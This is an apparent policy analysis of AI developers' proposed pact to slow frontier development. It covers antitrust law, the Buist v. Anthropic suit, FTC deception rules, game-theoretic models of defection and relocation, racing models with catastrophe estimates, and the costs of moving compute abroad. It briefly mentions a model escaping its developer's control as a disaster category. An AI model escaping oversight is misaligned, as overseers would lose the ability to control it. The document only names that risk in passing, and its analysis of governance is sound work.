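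Expelling the company from an association is legally safer. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that expulsion from a purchasing cooperative was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. The Frontier Model Forum might therefore be able to expel a member that broke its safety rules. Its legal position would be strongest if the expelled company could do well without the Forum, but expulsion would then be a weak punishment.

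Each company remains free to decide alone that it will stop holding back. That is lawful, but it ends the slowdown.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over the alleged agreement to slow down. They filed the case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in federal court in northern California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying subscribers. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they want an injunction and treble damages, which are three times the loss they can prove.

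The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer that his rivals accepted. They note that Amodei wrote about needing a waiver from competition law, and that Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, Chris Lehane of OpenAI confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew about the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

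CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs as arguing that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This is essentially the reasoning of the 1978 engineers' case. The plaintiffs do not claim that the dangers are invented.

Plaintiffs may have trouble proving that there was an agreement. Endorsing a rival's essay does not commit a company to do anything, and Musk's three-word reply is especially weak evidence. The weeks of joint work that Lehane described could matter more, but only if the companies discussed how fast to develop or release models. If they discussed ways of containing rogue agents, that helps the defendants.

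The plaintiffs must also show that the slowdown harmed them. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers argued that Google's agreements to be the default search engine had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. The subscribers in *Buist* must show that they would have had better models without the alleged agreement. OpenAI's announced pauses might help them, but OpenAI had good reasons of its own to pause.

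The case was still at an early stage on 8 November, when Legal 500 described it as a proposed class action and mentioned no ruling. Even if the plaintiffs lose, the prospect of treble damages and years of litigation gives company lawyers a reason to keep safety talks vague.

### The request for an exemption

Amodei had asked the government to mediate talks between developers or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Many conversations about safety are already lawful, so the narrow waiver might change little. The broad exemption would permit the kind of agreement that section 1 probably forbids.

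An antitrust exemption had some support in Congress. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September that senators had tried to attach one to defence legislation. The developers were less united. *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (Tom's Hardware) quoted a statement in which Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin.

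FTC chair Andrew Ferguson was skeptical of combining regulation with an antitrust exemption. He said it "sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the companies would be protecting themselves from competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more accommodating. He thought existing law could handle coordination on safety and offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. According to Mondaq, the department was considering new guidance.

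Woodward's offer points to a modest solution in which a company describes a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and asks for a business review letter. The letter states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption, and their most common view was that such guidance would be useful. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing procedures leave developers more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

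But guidance only describes what the issuing agency intends to do. Courts may find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs and state governments can still sue. A favourable letter from the Justice Department would not have stopped the four subscribers from filing *Buist*.

An exemption passed by Congress could stop such lawsuits. It could also make a contractual penalty enforceable, which guidance cannot reliably do. Congress has already given joint research some protection through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act requires courts to judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and those that notify the government can limit their exposure to actual rather than treble damages. But a promise to do less research fits that law badly, and Holland & Knight considers its protection for pacing only partial.

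Several of the Chamber's experts did not trust Congress to write an exemption. They feared that a statute would quickly go out of date or reflect short-term politics, and one noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. An exemption would also only permit an agreement, so a developer could still refuse to join, or leave whenever the contract allowed.

Former officials have defended leaving the law unchanged. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Antitrust Division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it, and that AI companies need not coordinate to deliver safe products. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, said existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products. They are probably right about exchanging information on threats. They are less convincing about pacing, because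 Anthropic, fearing that less careful rivals would carry on, has already dropped an unconditional promise to pause.

A regulation that applied to every large developer would deal with this problem better than an exemption. Companies can obey a statute without making an agreement with each other, and the government can punish violations by companies that never wanted the rule. Developers can also lobby for it together, since the Supreme Court generally protects joint petitions to government, even for laws that would reduce competition. They can therefore ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development, although agreeing on such a limit themselves would be legally risky.

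Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill in the autumn. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require testing, published safety plans and regular outside reviews. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it would foreseeably cause a disaster in the near term, killing or badly injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. The disaster would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. This power is much narrower than the general speed limit that Amodei requested at the end of November.

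Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory risk frameworks, but warns that a Democratic Congress and a Republican president make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC Chair Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety rules and permission to limit development together. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

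Critics are suspicious for two reasons. The first is David Sacks's complaint that there are fixed costs only large companies can absorb. The second is that a coordinated slowdown could preserve the existing ranking of companies. The leading developer would have more time to profit from its current model, and a challenger would find it harder to overtake it by training a much better one.

Anthropic's draft bill offers a reasonable answer to the concern that safety rules would burden small firms. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind it covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A start-up with twenty employees would have nothing to comply with. But the bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which gives critics reason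 to suspect that Anthropic wants lighter regulation overall.

Size thresholds do not resolve the worry about rankings. Amodei essentially replies that every leading developer would slow down and that the danger justifies it. He has also said he wants to preserve the American lead, so he accepts that pacing may protect some companies from foreign competition. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

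A company can sincerely fear its own technology and also enjoy protection from competitors, so examining executives' motives can't settle the dispute. But the design of the rules can reduce the risk of regulatory capture. For example, an official body rather than the companies could set the pace, and Congress could make the limits expire unless it renews them.

### A broken pledge as deception

Under consumer law, the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices, and the FTC generally considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC could act on a safety promise that one developer made alone, because it does not need an agreement between companies.

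Suppose a developer advertises that outside evaluators test every model before release, and then releases one that nobody outside the company has tested. The FTC would have a fairly good case, because the claim was specific, false and aimed at customers. A case based on a promise to keep risks "acceptable" would be much harder to make. A case based on a promise about internal models would also be much harder, since the company could argue that the promise had no effect on anyone's decision to subscribe.

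The FTC also generally can't stop a developer from openly withdrawing a promise, though it can punish one for pretending to keep it. For example, someone who subscribed to Claude after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause could hardly claim that the old policy had misled them.

The usual remedy is weak as well. For a first offence, the FTC typically obtains an order requiring the company to stop making misleading claims and to submit to monitoring. It usually cannot fine a company that has not broken an earlier order or a specific rule. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court removed the agency's quickest way to get money back for consumers, leaving it with slower procedures.

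A second violation can bring serious penalties. Facebook settled privacy charges with the FTC in 2011 without paying a fine, then agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. The risk of such a fine is some deterrent for a company that expects to be in business for decades. But if a developer breaks a promise not to train a dangerous model, the first breach may be the one that matters, and an order about advertising would let the developer keep the model.

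Customers can sue too. NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing* reports that a judge allowed subscribers to pursue claims that Anthropic misled them by advertising "5x or 20x more usage" on its premium plans. Those subscribers can compare the usage they expected with what they received. A customer who paid $100 a month for a model whose developer skipped a safety test, and who suffered no harm as a result, would struggle to say how much they had lost.

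### European competition law

The European Union's equivalent of section 1 is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The agreements it forbids include those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", wording that fits a cap on training compute fairly well. An illegal agreement is automatically void, so a company could not use it to collect a penalty from another that broke it. The European Commission can also fine each participant up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

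In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology for cleaning diesel emissions. The three had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The carmakers had not fixed prices, so the case shows that an agreement about technical development alone can breach EU competition law.

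AI developers would have a stronger case than the carmakers, because the carmakers held back a technology that protected the public. Article 101 allows an otherwise illegal agreement if it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. A shared safety test could plausibly qualify. A general slowdown would struggle to meet the first condition unless the companies could show that it improved the technology and did not just delay it.

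American and European competition law can both apply to agreements made abroad that have substantial effects on their own markets. Developers that want to sell in those markets would therefore still face the legal risk if they signed their agreement in Singapore or moved their headquarters there.

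## When a firm gains by breaking an agreement and leaving

Even if no court will enforce a safety agreement, the developers that signed it can respond to a breach by ending their own restraint. Whether that threat deters a firm depends on how much the firm would gain from the breach, how soon the others would react and how well the firm could do afterwards. In game theory, the study of decisions that affect each other, this can be written as a fairly simple condition, which is harder to meet when the firm can move abroad.

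### The gain from one breach

Suppose several developers have agreed to delay their next training runs, and in each period, such as a quarter or a year, every firm either complies or defects. While all comply, a firm earns C per period, mainly by selling its current models. A firm that defects trains a better model while its rivals wait. It earns D in that period because it wins customers from them and can use the new model in its own research. The others then abandon the agreement for good, and each firm earns P (for punishment) per period because they all spend heavily to outrun each other. D must be larger than C for firms to be tempted to defect, and C must be larger than P for them to want the agreement.

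The firm's patience matters because the gain comes first and the loss later. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, δ, the value today of one dollar of profit in the next period. If δ is 0.9, next period's dollar is worth 90 cents now. Complying forever is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth D + δP/(1 − δ). The firm complies if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to:

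δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

If C = 3, D = 5 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At that value, complying and defecting are both worth 6.

This is a low bar for a firm that is sure the contest will continue, since discounting profits at 10 percent a year gives a yearly discount factor of about 0.91. If the firm instead sees a 40 percent chance each year that one developer will pull decisively ahead and end the contest, its effective discount factor is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. An agreement is therefore harder to sustain among firms that expect the race to end soon, even if their investors are patient.

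*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that repeated dealings sustain cooperation only if the players are patient, the game repeats forever and everyone can observe what the others do, and that AI development does not meet these conditions. These obstacles are real, but the paper overstates them. The game need not last forever as long as nobody knows which period will be the last, and slow detection raises the threshold for cooperation but does not necessarily make it impossible.

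### Adding a way out

Now let the firm move to a country outside the agreement. It pays a one-off relocation cost, R, in the period when it defects, and from then on it earns E per period, its outside option, instead of P. Defecting and leaving is worth D − R + δE/(1 − δ). The firm therefore stays and complies if:

δ ≥ (D − R − C)/(D − R − E)

This holds as long as D − R is larger than both C and E. With the same numbers as before and E = 2, a free move raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67. The firm with a discount factor of 0.55 would comply if it could not move, but it leaves when moving is free.

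A relocation cost of 1 brings the threshold back down to 0.5. Raising the cost further doesn't lower the threshold any more in this example, because the firm can still defect without moving, and deterring that requires a discount factor of at least 0.5.

| Situation (C = 3, D = 5, P = 1) | Lowest discount factor at which the firm complies |
|---|---|
| No exit | 0.50 |
| Free exit, E = 2 | 0.67 |
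| Exit at a cost of 1, E = 2 | 0.50 |
| Free exit, E = 3 | None below 1 |
| No exit, breach unseen for two periods | 0.71 |
| Free exit, E = 2, breach unseen for two periods | 0.82 |

Once E reaches C, the threshold reaches 1 and no amount of patience is enough. The firm gains once from defecting and then earns at least as much as it would have by complying, so the others have nothing to threaten it with.

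Only a high relocation cost can then keep the firm in the agreement. If E equals C, R must be at least D − C, or 2 in the example. If E is higher than C, moving pays back over time, so a more patient firm is more willing to leave. With E = 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, R would have to be at least 11, almost four times the profit per period from complying.

For an AI developer, E depends on whether it can still buy chips, hire researchers and sell to rich customers after it moves. Export controls on chips and rules based on where a firm sells both lower E. R includes building or renting new data centres and replacing staff who will not move. A fine would in effect add to R if the authority could collect it from a firm that had left.

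Competition law limits how far the remaining firms can lower P, since a joint boycott of the defector may be illegal. P is therefore mostly what the firm expects to earn in an open race. A developer that expects to win the race may not see it as much of a punishment. If P were 2.5 instead of 1, the threshold without exit would be 0.8.

### A breach that nobody notices

If the others take k periods to discover the breach, the firm earns D in each of them before the punishment starts. It then complies only if δᵏ is at least (D − C)/(D − P). In the example, the minimum δ is therefore the k-th root of 0.5, which is 0.71 for two periods and 0.84 for four. Delay and exit also compound each other (see the last row of the table).

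In AI, k could be long because outsiders can't easily see internal use. Embedded evaluators would help mainly by shortening k. They would not change E, so a firm with an attractive place to go might still defect while they watched, and then leave.

The condition leaves out a danger that frontier AI firms share. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement may raise the risk of a disaster that destroys its own business along with everyone else's, which makes defecting less attractive than D suggests. Several economists have built models of the race that include this risk.

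### Three labs and a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents the most detailed of these models. It studies three labs competing during the "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends a fixed 5 percent of its compute on safety research, chooses a constant share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

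A lab that does research faster reaches the end of the period sooner, which improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A lab one year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning. But a more capable model is more dangerous once it exists, and training a model whose properties are still unknown adds further danger. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both risks. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

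Gan compares labs that each choose their own speed with labs under a common rule that sets a single research share to maximise their joint profits.

| | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

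Labs race because each one gains by moving a month faster. Under the common rule, the industry accepts another month of delay if it lowers cumulative hazard (roughly, the monthly risks added together) by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 points, 33 times as much. Of this, 0.25 points come from ordinary impatience for profit and 0.5 from the lab counting only a third of the danger it adds. The remaining 7.5 come from the prize for arriving first, which a lab can win from its rivals but the industry as a whole cannot increase by hurrying.

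The prize therefore looks like the main cause, though its share depends on which of the two causes is removed first, because they reinforce each other. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the danger it adds, removing the prize closes only 39 percent of the gap.

These figures are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the importance of arriving early so that racing labs choose to spend half their compute on research. The 18 months are an assumption, and the 69 months follow from it and others, including that compute doubles every six months throughout. By month 69 a lab would have nearly 3,000 times the compute it started with, which is why even a 0.06 percent share is eventually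 enough for it to reach the end. If chips or electricity ran short, the slow path would take much longer.

The result that labs race faster than the industry itself would want holds under many changes to the inputs. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. But if the probability at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, the danger in the model is too small to explain why labs would spend as little as half their compute on research. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the probability for full-speed development should be higher than a general estimate. That is reasonable, but it does not show that the probability is 25 percent, let alone 75.

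In the model, all the labs face the same rule and each chooses its research share once. There is no other country to move to and no later period in which rivals can punish a breach. R and E have no counterpart. The 69 months are therefore what a common rule might achieve if no lab could leave, and the model cannot show how costly leaving would have to be for the rule to hold. It does suggest that a lab that had to spend 0.06 percent of its compute on research would gain a great deal by speeding up while the others kept to the rule.

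### Why audits leave the race unslowed

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, which provides for audits but does not limit speed. Each lab can still choose what share of its compute to spend on capability research, and it gains as much as before from arriving early. The three labs therefore keep spending half their compute on that research.

Audits could still push labs to take more care. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. But the labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, because extra safety work makes each month of haste less dangerous. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1 percent.

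Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If it became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept their old speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent. But the labs speed up, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain.

The size of this response is doubtful because the model leaves out revenue during the takeoff period. A lab in the model can spend 25 percent of its compute on safety and 75 percent on research, with none left for customers, and lose nothing. A real company with investors and electricity bills would stop well short of that. Whatever the exact numbers, an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own safety procedures has no reason to object if it follows them quickly. If the companies did agree on a speed limit, the same auditors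 could help detect a breach sooner.

### Whether one firm's restraint spreads

A developer considering a pause on its own needs to know how its rivals will respond. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This drop is about 27 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves.

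In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about restraint. Firms in their model divide limited resources between speed and safety. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work. This can leave every firm better off.

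The size of the prize explains part of the difference. In Gan's model with three labs, a little restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what a surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. In Gan's main example, the prize is exactly three times that amount, so a little restraint doesn't change the others' speed, and only a large cut by the first lab makes them slow down. Nobody has measured the actual size of the prize, so neither paper can be used to predict how Google will respond to Anthropic's next pause.

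The promise must also be convincing, because rivals have little reason to change their plans in response to a promise that a firm can withdraw at any time. Under the exit condition, a developer with a high E and a low R will find it hard to make a convincing promise, even if it intends to keep it.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once enough firms have entered the market, they keep racing even though they expect a net loss on average. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so each firm may as well try to win. This could explain why executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it.

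In the racing models, more competitors generally mean more danger. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can skimp on safety to get ahead. Extra teams and greater enmity between them can both raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. If these models are right, mergers between developers might make the race safer, though competition authorities would have other reasons to oppose them.

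### Whether firms can restrain each other

In Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a pledge to go slowly collapses because labs choose their speed only once. Gan notes that firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model also choose once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time, so each can respond to the other. Safety improves at a fixed rate, g, which is slower than the firms' maximum speed of 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only if the more advanced firm moves ahead of safety.

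The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is compared with how profitable it is. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The two economists summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and find two cutoffs.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth from racing outweighs the danger even when both firms race. No agreement to keep level with safety can last.
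- Between that value and (1 − g)α, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing forever is no longer stable. The leading firm would do better to slow down for a while, even against a rival that never does.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls between the cutoffs, so the firms could either both race or both hold back. A leading firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing is about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. That loss is enough to keep both firms racing if neither expects the other to stop, although both would be better off holding back.

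In the middle range, the threat of a race can keep both firms to the agreement. If each can see and respond to the other's progress immediately, a defector has no time to collect the one-off gain in the earlier condition. The agreement then holds whenever the firms do better under mutual restraint than in a mutual race. If firms can hide their internal models, a defector has time to build a lead that its rival cannot close. If safety advances at half the maximum speed, six months of undetected racing would produce a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh show that, over much of the middle range, restraint fails once the delay in detection passes a critical length. If the danger is high enough, restraint survives any delay, because a firm that races in secret endangers itself.

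Neither firm can leave in this model, and moving abroad would not protect it from the disaster. This gives some reassurance, since a developer that believes the danger is high gains little from escaping the rules. But firms disagree about the danger, and the firm that thinks it is lowest is the most likely to move. That may also be the firm others would least want racing unobserved.

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that the race can stop only if firms bear the cost of ruin themselves, and calculates how much legal liability this would require. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold back without any liability because a disaster ends their profits. Losing those profits already makes a firm bear some of the cost of ruin, so the two views partly agree. But even a company that loses everything in bankruptcy may lose only a tiny fraction of what everyone else does. Liability could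 make firms more cautious, but only if a court could reach their assets, which is another reason it matters where a company keeps them.

### Whether firms should see each other's progress

Fudenberg and Koh's result supports openness, which they suggest an embedded evaluator could provide by tracking models before release. The abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, however, reports that the danger grows as teams know more about each other. The teams in that model race only once and cannot punish anyone afterwards. Information plausibly increases the danger there because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that a small cut in safety could put it ahead. When firms can respond to each other over time, the same information lets them catch a firm that cheats.

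*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second paper by the same two economists, finds that openness can make firms either more or less likely to stop early. In its model, each firm can stop developing for good, but its rival learns of this only after a delay. If the delay is long, a firm that stops cannot expect its rival to follow in time, and both may race until disaster strikes. Faster detection helps with that problem, but it also tempts each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. When the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster detection can therefore make early stopping less likely, and only much faster detection restores it.

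Evaluators could reduce the tension by telling every signatory whether each firm is keeping to the agreed limit, but not who is ahead or by how much. Firms would then know enough to respond to a breach, but would find it harder to judge whether cutting corners would win the race.

### Firms that never signed

Developers outside an agreement can defeat it without breaking any promise. They can earn something like D in every period, because they train freely while the signatories wait, and they pay no relocation cost because they have no need to move. This leakage can happen in several ways. Customers who want the best model may switch to an outsider. Chips the signatories no longer order become easier for others to buy. Researchers frustrated by a pause may join developers that have not paused.

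Leakage also weakens signatories' incentive to comply. Suppose outsiders take enough customers to reduce C, the profit from complying, from 3 to 2.5, while D, P and E stay the same. The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.63 without exit, and from 0.67 to 0.83 with free exit. If C fell to 2, it would equal the outside option, and no signatory that could move for free would stay. Each firm that left would presumably take more customers from those that remained.

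The amount of leakage is hard to predict and may even be negative. In Gan's racing model, when one lab slows down sharply, its rivals do less capability research because the race becomes less intense. They remain dangerous because they are still moving fast. When the leaders stop, outsiders also have less published work and fewer products to learn from.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for that loss, using a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At first the follower gets 81 percent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader halts, this source shrinks to nothing as the gap closes, and the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. A group of signatories with a clear lead could therefore pause for longer than the lead suggests, though not indefinitely.

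A rule that makes development safer in one country can raise the risk for the world. Gan tests a ceiling on monthly risk and a delay before developers can use new models for research. Both rules lower the probability that the leading country causes a catastrophe, but they raise the global probability if the follower keeps racing. They slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff period, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, which resembles the delay Gan tests. Gan's result depends on assumed numbers, but it supports Amodei's view that domestic limits need to be combined with controls on what reaches foreign developers.

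Bringing the follower into the agreement would deal with this kind of leakage, though perhaps only for a time. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes can reach the old frontier and the less time the other has to react. In Gan's example, the two countries can sustain a pause for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes any pause unsustainable.

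The time available also depends heavily on how much compute the follower has. If the follower had as much as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. A developer that moved its compute to a country outside the agreement could escape the rules, and if other developers there could use that compute, the move would also shorten how long everyone who stayed could safely wait.

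## Moving compute

A developer can put computing power beyond a country's rules in four ways. It can ship its installed chips abroad, build its next data centre in another country, rent capacity in a foreign data centre, or copy a model's weights to machines abroad and run it there. The cost ranges from tens of billions of dollars to almost nothing. Copying weights is the cheapest option, but it does little for a developer that wants to train a larger model.

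| Move | Cost | Lead time | Main limits | What it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship installed chips | Freight, lost use of the chips and a new building for them | Weeks, if a building with power is waiting | Power, export permission, whoever owns the chips | Training and running models |
| Build the next site abroad | Roughly $30 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, including chips | One to four years | Power, permits, chip supply, finance | Training and running models |
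| Rent abroad | Over $1 billion a month at frontier scale | Days to months if chips are free, otherwise a year or more | Spare capacity and the landlord's consent | Running models, and training if the cluster is large enough |
| Copy weights | Almost nothing, apart from chips to run the model on | Minutes to hours | Fear of theft, and chips at the other end | Running models and modest further training |

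### Where the chips stand

The United States has most of the compute that a pacing agreement would need to cover. In May 2025 it had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, according to Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, and China was second with 15 percent. GPUs are the chips that do most AI training, and a cluster links many of them together. The American share of data centres is smaller, at 45 percent by an estimate cited in Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora*, but that count treats a small server hall the same as a campus that uses as much electricity as a city.

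The five largest sites in Epoch AI's *Data centers* are all American. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis comes first at 1,246 megawatts, followed by Amazon's Indiana site for Anthropic at 1,037 and Oracle's Texas site for OpenAI at 824. Another edition of the list put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts and included one foreign site in the top five, DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, at 473. Epoch AI (2026) reports that about 80 percent of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch tracks mostly American sites, so it may miss some large ones elsewhere.

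Many developers do not own the chips they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their compute, often from these companies, so they would need someone else's agreement to move it.

Companies have also announced 300 gigawatts of American data centres for 2027 to 2030, with the most in Texas, Virginia, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Georgia, according to *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) by the research firm Rystad Energy. Rystad expects them to complete only 121 gigawatts of that in those years. Malaysia is one of the most popular foreign destinations, and companies have announced a little over 6 gigawatts there, according to the Russian-language article *Google вложит $15 млрд в дата-центры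 Малайзии* (2026). Asia's share may still grow. Sunnucks cites a McKinsey projection that Asia will account for 34 percent of global data-centre demand by 2030, though that figure includes much more than frontier AI.

### Shipping installed chips

Freight would be one of the smaller costs of moving compute. A common Nvidia rack with 72 chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so a gigawatt of computing equipment would fill about 7,700 racks and weigh over 10,000 tonnes. Moving it would take around a hundred flights by large cargo aircraft, which would cost little compared with the tens of billions of dollars the chips are worth.

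Finding somewhere to run the chips is harder. They need a building with a gigawatt of electricity and enough cooling, and such buildings are rarely empty. A developer that did find one would probably prefer to fill it with new chips and keep the old ones working at home. The developer earns nothing from chips in transit and still owes whatever it agreed to pay for them. Anthropic has about $161 billion of equipment lease obligations related to the chip designer Broadcom, most of which it cannot cancel, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

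The US government can also block chip exports. Stanislav Kazanov of the consultancy Innowise told Sunnucks that the computers for any foreign data centre would need US government permission.

Smugglers can still move chips across borders in large quantities. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. The data do not prove that smugglers moved that many, and $3 billion is roughly a tenth of the cost of one gigawatt-scale site. A developer emptying a well-known data centre in Texas would also be much easier to spot than a trader shipping a few crates of chips.

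### Building the next site abroad

Building new sites abroad is a more practical way to move compute than relocating existing chips. A company that needs more capacity anyway pays only the difference in cost between building at home and building abroad. Global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If that continues, the chips installed today will make up about 9 percent of the total in two years, so a rule that covered only existing American data centres would soon miss most of the world's compute.

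But a developer can't use a foreign site to avoid a limit that takes effect next month unless it ordered the site long before. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the gigawatt-scale sites Epoch tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to build.

Training is better suited to a distant site than serving customers is, because the chips exchange data mainly with each other rather than with users. Kazanov expects training centres to go abroad more readily, and names Malaysia, India, Canada and Mexico as possible destinations. Thomas Anglero, who runs the Norwegian AI firm MerkabaPhi, told Sunnucks that a data centre in Europe or Asia would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI because of the delay in reaching American users. He probably exaggerates, at least for chatbots. A signal can cross the Atlantic and return in about a tenth of a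 second, while a chatbot often takes several seconds to write its answer.

A frontier developer may use less than half of its compute to serve customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this, about two-thirds, went to training, research and internal use. A pacing agreement would mainly limit this work, which is also the easiest to locate abroad.

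### Rebuilding a one-gigawatt site

Replacing a one-gigawatt American site with one in another country could cost about $32 billion, presumably including chips, which is nearly twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. This estimate is based on the Indiana site that Anthropic uses, which cost about $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, according to Tech Jack Solutions, which cites Epoch.

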